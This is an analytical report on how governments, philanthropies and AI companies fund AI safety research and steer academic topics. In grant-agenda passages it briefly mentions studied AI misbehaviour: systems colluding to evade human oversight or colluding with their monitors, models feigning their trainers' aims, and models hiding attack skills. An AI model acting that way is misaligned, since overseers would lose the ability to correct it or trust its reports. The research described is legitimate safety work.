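The Singapore list isn't independent of the funders either. Its contributors include staff of the UK institute and of frontier companies. Bengio sat on the list's steering committee, advises the Alignment Project on its research focus, and led the international report that guided Canada's first choice of topics. He also received one of Canada's first ten grants. The Alignment Project had conflict-of-interest rules and separate panels to assess applications, so these roles don't imply that anyone favoured LawZero. But agreement between the Singapore list and a government's awards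 could arise because the same scientists advised both.

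## What philanthropies ask academics to study

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, began funding AI safety in 2015, eight years before Britain set up its institute. So few academics then worked on the risks of advanced AI that a call for proposals on set topics would have attracted few good ones. The philanthropy mostly paid for research centres and training. In 2016 it gave the University of California, Berkeley about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and in 2019 it gave Georgetown University $55 million for a centre on security and emerging technology. Alexander Berger recalls in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that these early recipients had a lot of freedom to try different approaches.

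The policy grants had a narrower purpose. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains that relatively few people in AI governance shared the funder's concern with "transformative AI", meaning AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy therefore paid for scholarships and career advice as well as research. A scholarship can steer a student who hasn't chosen a topic yet, although those who applied may already have shared the concern.

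### The 2025 call for technical research

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy published *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. Open Philanthropy was mainly worried that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them and harm people in the process. It marked eight areas as favourites and said it would set a high bar for three others.

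| Cluster | Areas | Favourites | High bar | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Whether AI systems could work together to evade human oversight |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Models that pretend to share their trainers' aims |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Catching harmful actions from a model's internal activity |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the chance of very rare failures |
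| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | New ways to align systems far more capable than people |

An academic could do nearly all of this work with a computer and access to language models. None of the 21 areas covers how patients, pupils or employees are affected when an organisation adopts AI.

Open Philanthropy said that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew and was not a list of the objectively most important ones. The UK AI Security Institute's detailed questions on debate had the same bias, so in both cases the topics depended partly on who was on the staff.

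The high bar applied to some of the most speculative work, including conceptual research on AI risk and new approaches to superintelligence. Braun (2026) complained in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that job and funding incentives in AI safety work against ambitious research. One reply was that ambitious attempts to explain the inner mechanisms of neural networks had probably hurt the field, because the people involved could have done something more useful. If that is right, a high bar for speculative work is an improvement, so whether one sees the bar as a distortion depends on how much one expects such work to achieve.

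Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply, and applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and could pay for anything from computing to a new professor's first laboratory. Grants for new laboratories may have the most lasting effect, because a professor who sets up a laboratory to study deceptive models will probably recruit students to do the same, much as newcomers in Holman and Bruner's simulation copy an existing researcher's methods.

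Awards can closely match what a funder wants. Ohio State University's *Event Recap*, from a session introducing faculty to funders, reports that the university's faculty had received over $800,000 from Coefficient Giving for research on failures of generalisation, unintended behaviour by AI agents, and language models that collude with the systems monitoring them. All three subjects would have fitted the 2025 call. Whether the call redirected anyone at Ohio State depends on what they were working on before.

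### Spending by topic

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found that about two-thirds of Open Philanthropy's technical grant money in 2024 had instead gone to evaluations and benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. Most of those grants came from a single earlier call for proposals on benchmarks. In the comments, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker agreed with most of the analysis.

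Berger's letter puts technical safety giving at $46 million for 2024. If two-thirds of that went to evaluations, about $15 million was left for everything else, close to the $12 million Transformer counted for alignment and oversight. The two low figures support each other, although they come from different classifications.

The emphasis on benchmarks appears to have been short-lived, based on Open Philanthropy's grants database. Of 25 consecutive entries from around early 2025, 24 list amounts, which total $27.9 million. Judging by their titles, about $5.4 million of this was for technical research, and only about 15% of that $5.4 million was for evaluations and benchmarks. The sample is small, and a couple of large grants could change the percentage a lot. But if one call for proposals can account for most of a year's technical portfolio, a single year's figures are a poor guide to a philanthropy's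 lasting preferences.

Another commenter on the 2024 analysis thought the focus on evaluations was a mistake because government safety institutes already specialised in them. If the institutes did, a philanthropy and several governments were all encouraging the field to work on evaluations, and replacing philanthropic money with government money, or the reverse, would have changed little about what the field studied.

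### Resolution and the universities' share

Universities received $11.4 million, or 41% of the money in the same 25 entries, plus one grant to the University of Texas at Austin with no amount listed. But $9 million of that went to two projects, one on AI governance at Oxford and one on trends in AI and their impacts at MIT. Only about $2.4 million went to universities for technical safety research and training.

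The big grants of 2026 went outside academia. Coefficient Giving made its largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, whose work on debate featured heavily in the British institute's call. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far. Resolution plans to develop alignment theory with a lot of help from AI. It contrasts its pace with work done at "academic speed" and pays well above academic norms.

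Together with the grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI described earlier, that makes about $298 million for three independent organisations over several years. These grants don't show that money is leaving universities, because a funder's announcements naturally feature its largest grants, and universities could receive more money than in 2025 even if their share fell. Resolution also plans to pass a small part of its grant on to outside researchers. Coefficient Giving has put $10 million into an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and many of them will presumably keep their university posts.

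Coefficient Giving has a practical reason to favour large independent organisations. By Manifund's count, it made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million, or an average of $1.8 million each. At that average, it would need more than 560 grants to give away the $1 billion expected for 2026, and it says staff time is already the main limit on its work. Making larger grants would save staff time, but few university groups could spend a $20 million grant.

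Coefficient Giving is also preparing for more money. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports Berger's projection that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Organisations that can grow quickly would be best placed to use it, and Coefficient Giving is looking for people to found more such organisations through *Project Tailwind* (2026).

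Generous philanthropic funding could reduce academic work on a topic by drawing researchers out of universities. Suppose four of the ten professors who work on alignment theory leave for Resolution. The field as a whole may get more alignment theory done, because the four have better pay and more computing power. But universities lose 40% of their specialists in the subject, who would also have supervised future students. A study of university publications could then show work on the topic declining even if the field as a whole was producing more.

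### Other donors worried about advanced AI

Another early donor besides Coefficient Giving was the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. In 2015 it used a donation from Elon Musk to give about $7 million to 37 research projects, mostly at universities. Smaller donors have supported particular subjects. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, started with $15 million from a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic. Manifund still lists cooperation between advanced AI systems among Macroscopic's interests, along with misuse and the welfare of AI systems.

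The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest to supporting the research that the British government left out of its alignment call. Its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, wants to restrict AI through measures such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, according to Manifund. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that 86% of the fund's $34.2 million in 2025 went to AI. Much of the work on restricting AI is probably policy and advocacy, so a donor's interest in it may not produce many academic papers.

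According to the same analysis, many organisations the fund had supported had turned mainly to AI in the previous year or two. AI had become far more prominent in those years, and other donors were offering much more money, so the shift may not mean that the fund redirected them.

Schmidt Sciences asks for more conventional work. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) describes the program's 27 projects as developing technical methods for testing and evaluating large language models. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* adds that recipients could get computing power from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and access to OpenAI's models. That access makes experiments on OpenAI's models cheaper than those on a competitor's, even though OpenAI isn't the main funder.

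The foundation's 2026 call offered up to $1 million for focused projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones. Granted AI (2026), a site for grant seekers, describes the call as a request for scientific work, "not policy analysis". A law professor studying liability for AI accidents would therefore have had little reason to apply.

### Foundations that pay for work on present harms

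A second group of foundations starts from harms people already face. In October 2025, ten of them launched Humanity AI, a $500 million commitment over five years. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* names Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and Omidyar Network among the members and lists the main subjects as democracy, education, work, the arts and security. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes the aim as reducing wealthy developers' control over the technology.

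Humanity AI announced its first $18 million in awards in May 2026. Cummings (2026) reports in *Humanity AI's $500M Coalition Just Made Its First $18M Bet* that nine organisations received $500,000 each and that another $3 million went to a project on AI and civic life led by the research institute Data & Society. Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026) lists recipients including the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, and DAIR, a research institute critical of large AI companies.

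| Funder | What it mainly asks for | Typical recipients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | Alignment, oversight, AI policy, training | Independent research organisations, university groups |
| Schmidt Sciences | Technical science of testing and safety | University groups |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Reducing the risk of human extinction | Organisations |
| Humanity AI | Effects on work, democracy, education and culture | Civil society groups, independent institutes |

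The two groups can draw different research questions from the same event. If a chatbot encourages a teenager's delusions, an alignment researcher may ask how training produced that behaviour and how to change it. Someone at a civil society group may ask why the company released the product to teenagers and who is liable. A university could host either project, but the researchers would probably apply to different foundations.

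Counts of AI safety funding often leave out the second group. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* deliberately excludes near-term concerns such as effects on the labour market, and Manifund's table has no row for MacArthur, Ford or Omidyar. Including these funders would make philanthropy look more varied, but most of the money would still come from the first group. Humanity AI's commitment averages $100 million a year across all its subjects, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

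A hospital trial of how nurses respond to an AI system's mistakes falls outside Coefficient Giving's 2025 call and Schmidt Sciences' focus on technical methods. The recipients of Humanity AI's first grants named above are institutes and advocacy or journalism groups, not universities that run clinical trials. Foundations interested in the results may therefore be more willing to fund commentary on such harms than expensive measurements of them.

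Coefficient Giving has started to fill part of the gap. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises Coefficient's call for $10–30 million of work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The call covers policy and practical projects as well as research, but excludes proposals that only develop a new AI tool for a health problem. Public health researchers could apply even if they have no interest in misaligned AI.

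### How grantmakers choose

According to Manifund, most of Coefficient Giving's grants come from its own search for opportunities, not from open applications. A grantmaker may identify a missing project, look for someone to run it, and help them write the proposal. The grantmaker must therefore know, or be able to find, suitable people. A statistician at a university with no safety group may never hear about the opportunity, and so would not appear in any record of rejected applicants.

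Funding by invitation also makes steering harder to measure. The Swedish study relied on an open call, which let researchers follow rejected applicants as well as funded ones. If a foundation invites ten professors and funds nine, only one is left for comparison. The 2025 call should have left a much better comparison group, including people who got no further than the 300-word stage.

Fast decisions make contacts more important. Coefficient Giving approved the money for the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This speed can greatly help a researcher who would otherwise wait a year for a research council, but it leaves little time for outside review. Britain's first safety grants, by contrast, relied heavily on outside reviewers.

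The people who make the grants often come from the field they fund. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Coefficient Giving has supported since 2019, offers fellows placements with the philanthropy's technical team. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* says these fellows will investigate grants and help shape future calls for proposals. They will understand technical proposals better than an outsider would, but they are also more likely to recognise a good idea if it resembles what they learned in training.

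One critic, who had run an advocacy group seeking money from these funders, looked up the AI safety staff of five major donors and found none who appeared to have awarded grants at a conventional foundation. The critic also objected that the donors have no written scoring rules for most policy grants, so applicants can't tell what would count as success. The critic argued that because researchers outnumber advocates about four to one on the grantmaking teams, the donors are too comfortable funding academic-style papers and neglect the political work needed to act on them.

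The critic has an obvious interest in more money for advocacy, and the complaint about scoring rules applies better to policy than to technical research. The 2025 call included eligibility criteria and suggested projects for each area. Written rules make a funder's preferences visible, though they don't remove them, as the British institute's call showed. Academics who don't know how a funder will judge them will probably imitate earlier winners, which could narrow the agenda even if no one at the foundation intends it.

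Before the 2025 call, Peter Favaloro, a technical grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, responded to criticism that it spent too little on technical safety. He agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back spending. He added that when the team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

The second point is less convincing as a defence, because academics rarely prepare detailed proposals for a funder that isn't asking for them. In 2025, the year the call opened, technical safety giving reached $157 million, more than three times the previous year's total, and the team made over 200 grants. Berger credits the call with helping to increase giving. More capable AI models had also made experiments easier, so some of the funded projects may not have been possible a year earlier.

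### When the FTX Future Fund disappeared

The FTX Future Fund began in early 2022 with money from a cryptocurrency exchange, and AI safety was one of its main causes. That November the exchange went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned, and researchers lost grants they had been promised. In principle, the collapse was an unusually good test of whether funding affects what researchers study, because the exchange failed for reasons unrelated to anyone's research.

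Open Philanthropy had good reasons to rescue some of the projects, but doing so spoiled the test. The person running its technical grants had started only that autumn and spent the next few months mainly on these emergency grants. Open Philanthropy gave about $25 million in technical grants in 2022 and a similar amount by October 2023, but its staff had less time to look for new projects.

Open Philanthropy's rescue of Future Fund projects probably made the field more dependent on one donor's taste. If the Future Fund had backed ten projects and Open Philanthropy liked six of them, those six could continue, while the other four would have to find money elsewhere or stop. The projects most at risk would be the ones that only the Future Fund liked, which were what made its portfolio distinctive. Nobody appears to have checked this by tracking the researchers' papers, although such a study would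 be fairly inexpensive.

The Long-Term Future Fund is now closing, in a more orderly way than FTX did. Since 2017 it has made over 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, an average of a little over $40,000, and many went to individuals and new projects. EA Funds is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, which has about $1 million to start with and a similar but not identical scope. If early-career researchers drop subjects that only the old fund supported, its closure will be better evidence that funders steer research than the collapse of FTX is, because the change is smaller and its timing is clear.

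### Did philanthropy create the field or narrow it?

Berger's letter says that Coefficient Giving "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". The best example is MATS, which received its first $250,000 when it was a side project of a few people connected with Stanford. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes about 100 at a time. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

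That percentage doesn't measure the programme's effect, because MATS admits only 4–7% of applicants and people determined enough to get in might have found safety jobs anyway. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative. Many alumni also go to companies and government institutes, so MATS has done more for the field as a whole than for universities.

The claim is also much weaker for safety research in the broad sense. Between 2018 and 2022, the National Science Foundation probably spent several times as much on trustworthy AI as Open Philanthropy did on technical safety, and computer scientists would have studied robustness and privacy without philanthropists. But hardly any public money was available for alignment in 2015, and the early centres and fellowships let academics work on it openly instead of under a grant for something else.

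Critics of philanthropy's influence are in effect arguing that alignment research could have grown into something broader, since a field that barely exists is hard to narrow. They can point to Coefficient Giving's dominance among donors and to a list of topics that followed its evaluators' expertise. Berger also warns against the "strategic funder" who treats grantees almost as subcontractors.

Coefficient Giving's preferences have also changed quickly, so their narrowness is not the only problem. In 2024 most of its technical money went to evaluations. In 2025 its favourite topics were mostly experiments on misbehaving models, and it set a high bar for new approaches to superintelligence. In 2026 its largest grant went to a group developing theory for superintelligent systems. Each change may have been sensible, given how fast AI was improving, but a doctoral student who chose benchmarks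 in 2024 because of the available funding would have been only two years into a thesis when the Resolution grant was announced.

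## What frontier AI companies pay for, in money and in access

In July 2026 Anthropic announced a $200 million fund for economic research. That is about six times the total for six other company programmes for outside researchers, even counting the money philanthropists contributed to two of them. The smaller programmes cover alignment, dangerous capabilities, users' wellbeing and public policy. Companies also support academics with computing credits, data and fellowships, which can influence what they study as much as a grant does.

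### From superhuman AI to teenagers

In 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt offered $10 million through OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* for research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million. The topics included interpretability and "weak-to-strong generalisation", the study of what a strong model learns from a less capable supervisor. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. OpenAI said it was especially keen to bring new people into the field, so it was openly trying to redirect researchers.

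One of the awards looks more like selection of an existing agenda. *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (Oxford Department of Engineering Science, 2024) says the core of the winning proposal was the research agenda of a doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff. OpenAI didn't give Venhoff the idea, but without the grant Venhoff might have had to choose a topic that someone else would fund.

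The department put the acceptance rate below 2%. If OpenAI made 50 awards, that rate would mean more than 2,500 applications. If rejected applicants moved towards the topic as much as the winners, as happened in the Swedish study, OpenAI influenced much more research than it paid for. But many applicants were probably already interested in alignment.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropies in October 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, the four companies' industry body, said in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* that the fund would support only research on deployed versions of the most advanced models. An academic could use a grant to show that a released model helps with cyber-attacks, but not to test for this before release, when the company could still hold the model back.

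In a second round, the companies and their philanthropic partners gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, including four universities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Four of the 11 project titles mention biological threats or cybersecurity, which were missing from the 50 academic awards funded by the British and Canadian governments.

The fund has become less independent of the companies. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, managed it until June 2025, when the institute announced that it would close. The Frontier Model Forum now runs the fund and plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects.

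Apart from its contribution to Britain's Alignment Project, most of the money in OpenAI's recent calls has gone to research on current users and public policy. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) and OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) describe three programmes:

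| Subject | Money | Response | What recipients produce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health | Up to $2 million | Over 1,000 applications | Datasets, tests or findings that can inform OpenAI's safety work |
| Economic and social policy | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | Over 400 proposals, 14 awards | Reports, prototypes or datasets, after six months |
| Teenagers' development | $5 million, up to $1 million per project | Applications closed in October 2026 | An interim update and a final report to OpenAI |

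The mental health call was open for only 19 days, which favoured people who already had a project in mind. A psychiatrist who had never thought about chatbots would have struggled to find a technical partner and design a study in that time.

OpenAI gave its most detailed conditions for the research on teenagers. A panel of its own experts and advisers judges proposals partly on how well they complement OpenAI's internal research, and OpenAI may give preference to studies of ChatGPT. That possible preference gives a psychologist who had planned to compare several chatbots a reason to study only ChatGPT, though its billion users already make it an obvious subject.

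The grant conditions give OpenAI more influence over what researchers study than over what they conclude. OpenAI judges projects partly on whether they can produce trustworthy findings, favourable to AI companies or not. It strongly encourages recipients to publish but doesn't require it, so it may receive some findings that the public never sees. Recipients may also have to sign a grant agreement, which could add restrictions.

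The schedule suits short studies better than long ones. OpenAI planned to choose the projects by 13 November 2026 and wants an update, with early findings where appropriate, by the end of March 2027. A team following 13-year-olds until they are 17 would have little to report by then.

Anthropic has offered $5 million for tests of how AI models affect users' wellbeing. Recipients also get model access and technical help, and must make their tests open source, so critics and rival companies can use them too. Anthropic advises researchers on how to make the tests rigorous, for example by involving clinicians, simulating long conversations in which a user's distress emerges gradually, and checking for needless refusals as well as harmful answers.

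This guidance may well improve the tests, but it also commits the money to judging a model's replies. The tests don't follow real users to see whether their mental health gets better or worse, which would take much longer. In Holman and Bruner's heart drug case, the quick measure that companies favoured was badly misleading. Nothing shows that clinicians' ratings of chatbot replies mislead in this way, but only studies of users could rule it out. OpenAI's programme on teenagers does pay for such studies.

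### Anthropic's $200 million for economics

Anthropic published a set of economic policy proposals in June 2026. The new fund pays outsiders to test those proposals and to study other open questions. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) has five priorities:

1. **Workplaces.** Researchers could introduce AI systems to randomly chosen firms or teams, and compare systems designed with workers against systems that managers impose.
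2. **Changing jobs.** Projects could test retraining, apprenticeships and help with moving. One idea is a "fire drill" that rapidly expands programmes for job seekers across a whole American state.
3. **Income support.** Options include new rules for unemployment insurance and several years of unconditional payments that people could live on.
4. **Shares in AI's profits.** Researchers could test investment accounts or dividends for the public, and compare ways to pay for them, such as taxes on computing, automation or corporate profits.
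5. **Public spending.** Pilots could guarantee jobs to people who have been out of work for a long time, or create posts in schools, libraries and community health.

All of this counts as AI safety only under the Singapore Consensus's broad definition, which includes societal resilience. Under a narrower definition, Anthropic's largest programme for outside researchers isn't safety research.

The fund replaces a much smaller scheme. In 2025 Anthropic offered economists short awards to measure what AI was doing to jobs and productivity.

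| | 2025 awards | 2026 fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | $10,000–50,000, plus $5,000 in credits | Mostly $5–30 million, and never below $1 million |
| Type of work | Analysis of AI's economic effects | Large trials and pilots of possible remedies |
| Time | Results within six months | Longer projects, with findings shared at milestones |
| Applicants | Economists, data scientists and doctoral students | Universities, research institutes and nonprofits with experience of field experiments |

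The smallest possible grant is now 20 times the largest award of 2025. At the usual sizes, $200 million will pay for between seven and 40 projects. Anthropic says it found many small grants hard to manage and thinks large projects will achieve more. Coefficient Giving has had a similar problem.

Some of the questions need this much money. Paying 300 people $2,000 a month for three years costs $21.6 million, before paying any research staff. Separate $50,000 awards to individual economists wouldn't produce that trial. But a doctoral student with a good idea for analysing payroll records could have applied alone in 2025, and can now apply only as part of a large institutional project.

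The grants may also be large enough to redirect established researchers. The usual Economic Futures grant is larger than the roughly $4 million that Myers estimates it takes to redirect a biomedical scientist. A labour economist who has never studied AI might well be willing to start for $10 million. The comparison is loose, because applicants can't be sure of winning and much of the money in an income trial goes to the participants.

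Government and philanthropic programmes have paid for few expensive studies of people, and this fund could pay for more. A trial that introduced AI to randomly chosen hospital wards would fit the first priority if it measured how nurses work and learn, but would fit less well if its main purpose were to count how many patients the AI's mistakes harmed.

### Adapting to AI or slowing it down

Slowing the deployment of AI isn't among the fund's five priorities. The closest topic is how different taxes would affect adoption. The old scheme leaned further towards deployment, since its suggested questions included how to speed up "beneficial adoption" and reduce barriers for small businesses.

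Anthropic does study slower deployment itself. Anthropic (2026) published its in-house institute's research questions two months before it announced the fund. One is whether AI companies, working with governments, could control how fast AI spreads through each sector, much as central banks use interest rates to manage inflation. Another is how people could slow an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. Outsiders can work on these questions through a four-month fellowship with mentors from the institute. A fellow might write a useful paper in that time, but couldn't run anything like the trials that the $200 million will support.

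Researchers can still propose work on the topic missing from the fund's agenda, since Anthropic welcomes proposals outside its list. The awards will be better evidence of its preferences than the agenda. Some trials may also accidentally produce evidence about delay. If half the offices in an experiment get an AI system a year later than the rest, the researchers will learn how a year's wait affects jobs and output there.

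Several of the taxes on the list would cost Anthropic money, which suggests that the company wanted more than flattering research when it invited economists to compare taxes on computing and automation. But every option on the list assumes that AI will spread and that governments, employers and workers will have to adjust.

OpenAI's 14 policy grants also grew out of its own proposals, published in April 2026, which it invited outsiders to challenge as well as build on. One grant comes close to the subject of slowing AI. With this grant, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, will define signs that an AI system is improving itself out of control and decide which of them should trigger a response from companies and governments.

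When a company writes the list of policies and then pays for independent tests of them, officials may still end up choosing from the company's list, even if the tests are honest. Universities had little part in OpenAI's programme, and most of its grants went to think tanks and other policy organisations.

### Should social scientists take the money?

In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (September 2026), Cailin O'Connor, whose work with colleagues on industry influence appeared earlier, asked what the "funding-starved social sciences" would lose by taking Anthropic's $200 million.

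The same week, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans published a fuller criticism in the New York Times. Farrell (2026) quotes their main complaint about the AI companies in *How should social science think about AI?*: "They are more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it." They also warn, in a passage Matias (2026) quoted, that a world with industry money and no National Science Foundation (NSF) money for social science "will skew public debate".

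Their argument doesn't depend on anyone falsifying results. With Anthropic's fund, the worry would be that thirty excellent trials of retraining and income support make job displacement look like a problem with known remedies, while hardly anyone studies whether a particular industry should adopt AI more slowly.

The comparison with Coca-Cola is imperfect because research on supporting displaced workers draws attention to the harm AI may cause, while research on exercise drew attention away from soda. If the research on workers steers the debate, it does so by making displacement seem manageable and leaving other people to deal with it.

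Farrell also suspects that some of the money reflects senior executives' worry that AI is unpopular in the United States. The suspicion is reasonable, but Farrell offers no internal documents like those that revealed the tobacco companies' motives. The essay *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* suggests that companies may benefit even from research on extinction, because it makes their technology look powerful on a historic scale. If both reassuring and alarming research can count as evidence of self-interest, the topic a company chooses to fund is weak evidence of its motive.

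The best reason to take company money is that the alternatives are getting worse. Farrell reports that the Trump administration is eliminating NSF funding for economics, political science and sociology. Many social scientists have already left universities for AI companies. A professor who refuses company money may therefore run a much smaller study, or none. An industry-funded trial at a university, with findings released along the way, could easily be more useful to the public than the same researcher's work inside a company.

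The fund's effect depends largely on whether private money makes public money less likely to return. Farrell, Gopnik and Evans want social science funded in the public interest. If Congress sees $200 million from Anthropic as a reason to leave the NSF's programmes closed, the fund will add less to research funding than it appears to. If public funding would have stayed low anyway, the fund will pay for trials that nobody else was going to run, but it will also have unusual power over the subject, because economists who dislike its priorities will have few other funders.

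Anthropic has said it wants to support people with a range of views. When it launched the 2025 programme, a representative told Semafor that the company would like to be "politically agnostic" as far as possible (*Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*). That would help to prevent a bias towards one party's economists, but it wouldn't broaden the questions, since economists with different politics can study the same policy, such as wage insurance.

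### What credits and data make possible

Credits let researchers use a company's models for free, but they can't be spent on a student's salary or on paying trial participants. The $5,000 in credits that came with each of Anthropic's 2025 awards would cover five computational papers at the earlier figure of under $1,000 each, but hardly any of the cost of interviewing workers, so credits favour work that is already cheap.

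Credits also favour research on the donor's own models, even when the donor doesn't tell researchers what to study. Suppose a group has $10,000 to compare how two companies' chatbots respond to suicidal users, and the tests cost $10,000 for each chatbot. If one company gives the group $10,000 in credits, the group can afford the comparison. If the company gives $50,000, the group can study that company's chatbot in much more depth than its rival's.

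Other kinds of support open up different questions:

| Support | Easier to study | Still hard to study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credits for a closed model | How it answers thousands of prompts | Its internal activity and training data |
| Credits for training open-weight models | Whether further training removes safeguards or causes bad behaviour | A closed product with its own filters and users |
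| Summaries of usage data | What people do with the product | What happens to people who don't use it |
| A company fellowship | A problem that takes four or five months | Effects that take years to appear |

In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service. The credits are for safety research on open-weight models, which the company itself releases. One suggested experiment is to train a model in defensive cyber skills, such as spotting and fixing weaknesses, and measure how much it improves at both defence and attack. For example, if its defensive score rises from 40 to 60 and its attacking score from 40 to 45, the training has helped defenders more. The researchers would then have to check whether the model is hiding its attacking skills or has learned to suppress them, since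 an attacker could restore suppressed skills.

A researcher who can only send prompts to a closed model can't do this experiment, or study another topic on the list, whether safeguards survive when someone deliberately trains a model to drop them. Thinking Machines Lab has a commercial interest in finding safeguards that survive, because they would make it easier to justify releasing more models. But it also asks for negative results and for estimates of the worst harm a model could do after release, and either could strengthen the case against releasing one.

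Usage data leaves a company with more control, because the company decides what to collect and publish. Anthropic has promised to share more frequent and more detailed data on how people use its models at work. Economists can use this data to see, for instance, whether accountants are handing more tasks to the models. But a bookkeeper who lost a job to AI and never used the product wouldn't appear in it. The data that social media companies gave academics had similar gaps.

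Anthropic's institute lists among its questions which tools and transparency rules would let people outside the companies easily study real-world AI use. If it finds good ones and Anthropic adopts them, academics could choose more of their own research questions without asking for a grant.

Fellowships provide advice as well as access. OpenAI (2026) announced a safety fellowship running from September 2026 to February 2027, with a monthly stipend, computing support and OpenAI mentors. Fellows must produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper or dataset. They can't use OpenAI's internal systems, so they can't, for example, study how the company supervises its own AI agents. Five months with a mentor may still have a lasting effect on a fellow who hasn't settled on a subject.

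Some research needs only a company's permission. The terms of use may forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, but researchers have to try this to find out how well the safeguards work. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. Such a promise would cost a company very little compared with a grant programme, and it would protect people whose questions the company would never have funded. It wouldn't help anyone study an unreleased model or examine the internals of a closed one.

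### When AI does more of the research

The computing gap between companies and universities is older than large language models. Ahmed and Wahed cite estimates that the computing power used in AI research doubled about every two years until 2011, and every 3.4 months from 2012. At the faster rate, it grows roughly 130-fold in two years. The estimates end in 2019, so they don't describe the current rate, but they explain how universities fell behind so quickly.

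Ahmed and Wahed cite a study that counted 180 professors whom large companies hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. They also found that companies collaborated mainly with elite universities, so these partnerships did little to help the departments that had fallen furthest behind.

OpenAI treats the gap as a reason for a division of labour. According to Business Today (2026), the company believes frontier developers are in a unique position to do research that depends on advanced models and huge amounts of computing, while independent researchers explore other ideas. This division is probably efficient, but if a training method produces deceptive behaviour only in the largest models, outsiders may have to rely on the company to discover and disclose it.

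Academics could become more dependent on companies as AI systems take over more of the research. A hypothetical safety group spends $400,000 a year on four researchers and almost nothing on AI. If AI later does most of the coding, experiments and analysis, the group might employ one researcher for $100,000 and spend $300,000 on AI use. Three-quarters of its budget would go to companies whose products it may be studying. A price increase, or a model's refusal to help with an experiment that looks dangerous, could stop most of the group's work.

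Companies could influence what academics study by working faster. Farrell describes a dispute in September 2026 in which OpenAI overtook an outside mathematician on a major problem by using millions of dollars' worth of computing over a few days. A doctoral student choosing a thesis might reasonably avoid any safety problem that a company could solve in a week, even if no company intends to work on it.

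AI could also make academics less dependent. A professor with one student can now attempt software projects that once needed a team of engineers. The group in the example could also buy its AI from several competing companies or run an open-weight model. How much this helps will depend on whether academics can use models nearly as good as the ones company researchers have. OpenAI's safety fellows currently can't use its internal systems, and the AI Safety Fund's first round excluded unreleased models.

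Access may not be enough for universities with little computing equipment or engineering support. One of OpenAI's policy grants went to IMPA, a mathematics institute in Brazil, to work out what else a research institution needs to turn access to AI into scientific results, and how much that would cost.

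## Whether the three kinds of funder are independent of one another

A mix of funders protects a research agenda only if a project that one funder turns down has a real chance with another. But governments, philanthropies and frontier companies have ties to one another. Several big donors own or used to own shares in the companies, the companies pay into government programmes, and staff move between all three.

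### Counting funders that can disagree

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares. Dividing 1 by the total gives an effective number, which works for funders too:

*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)

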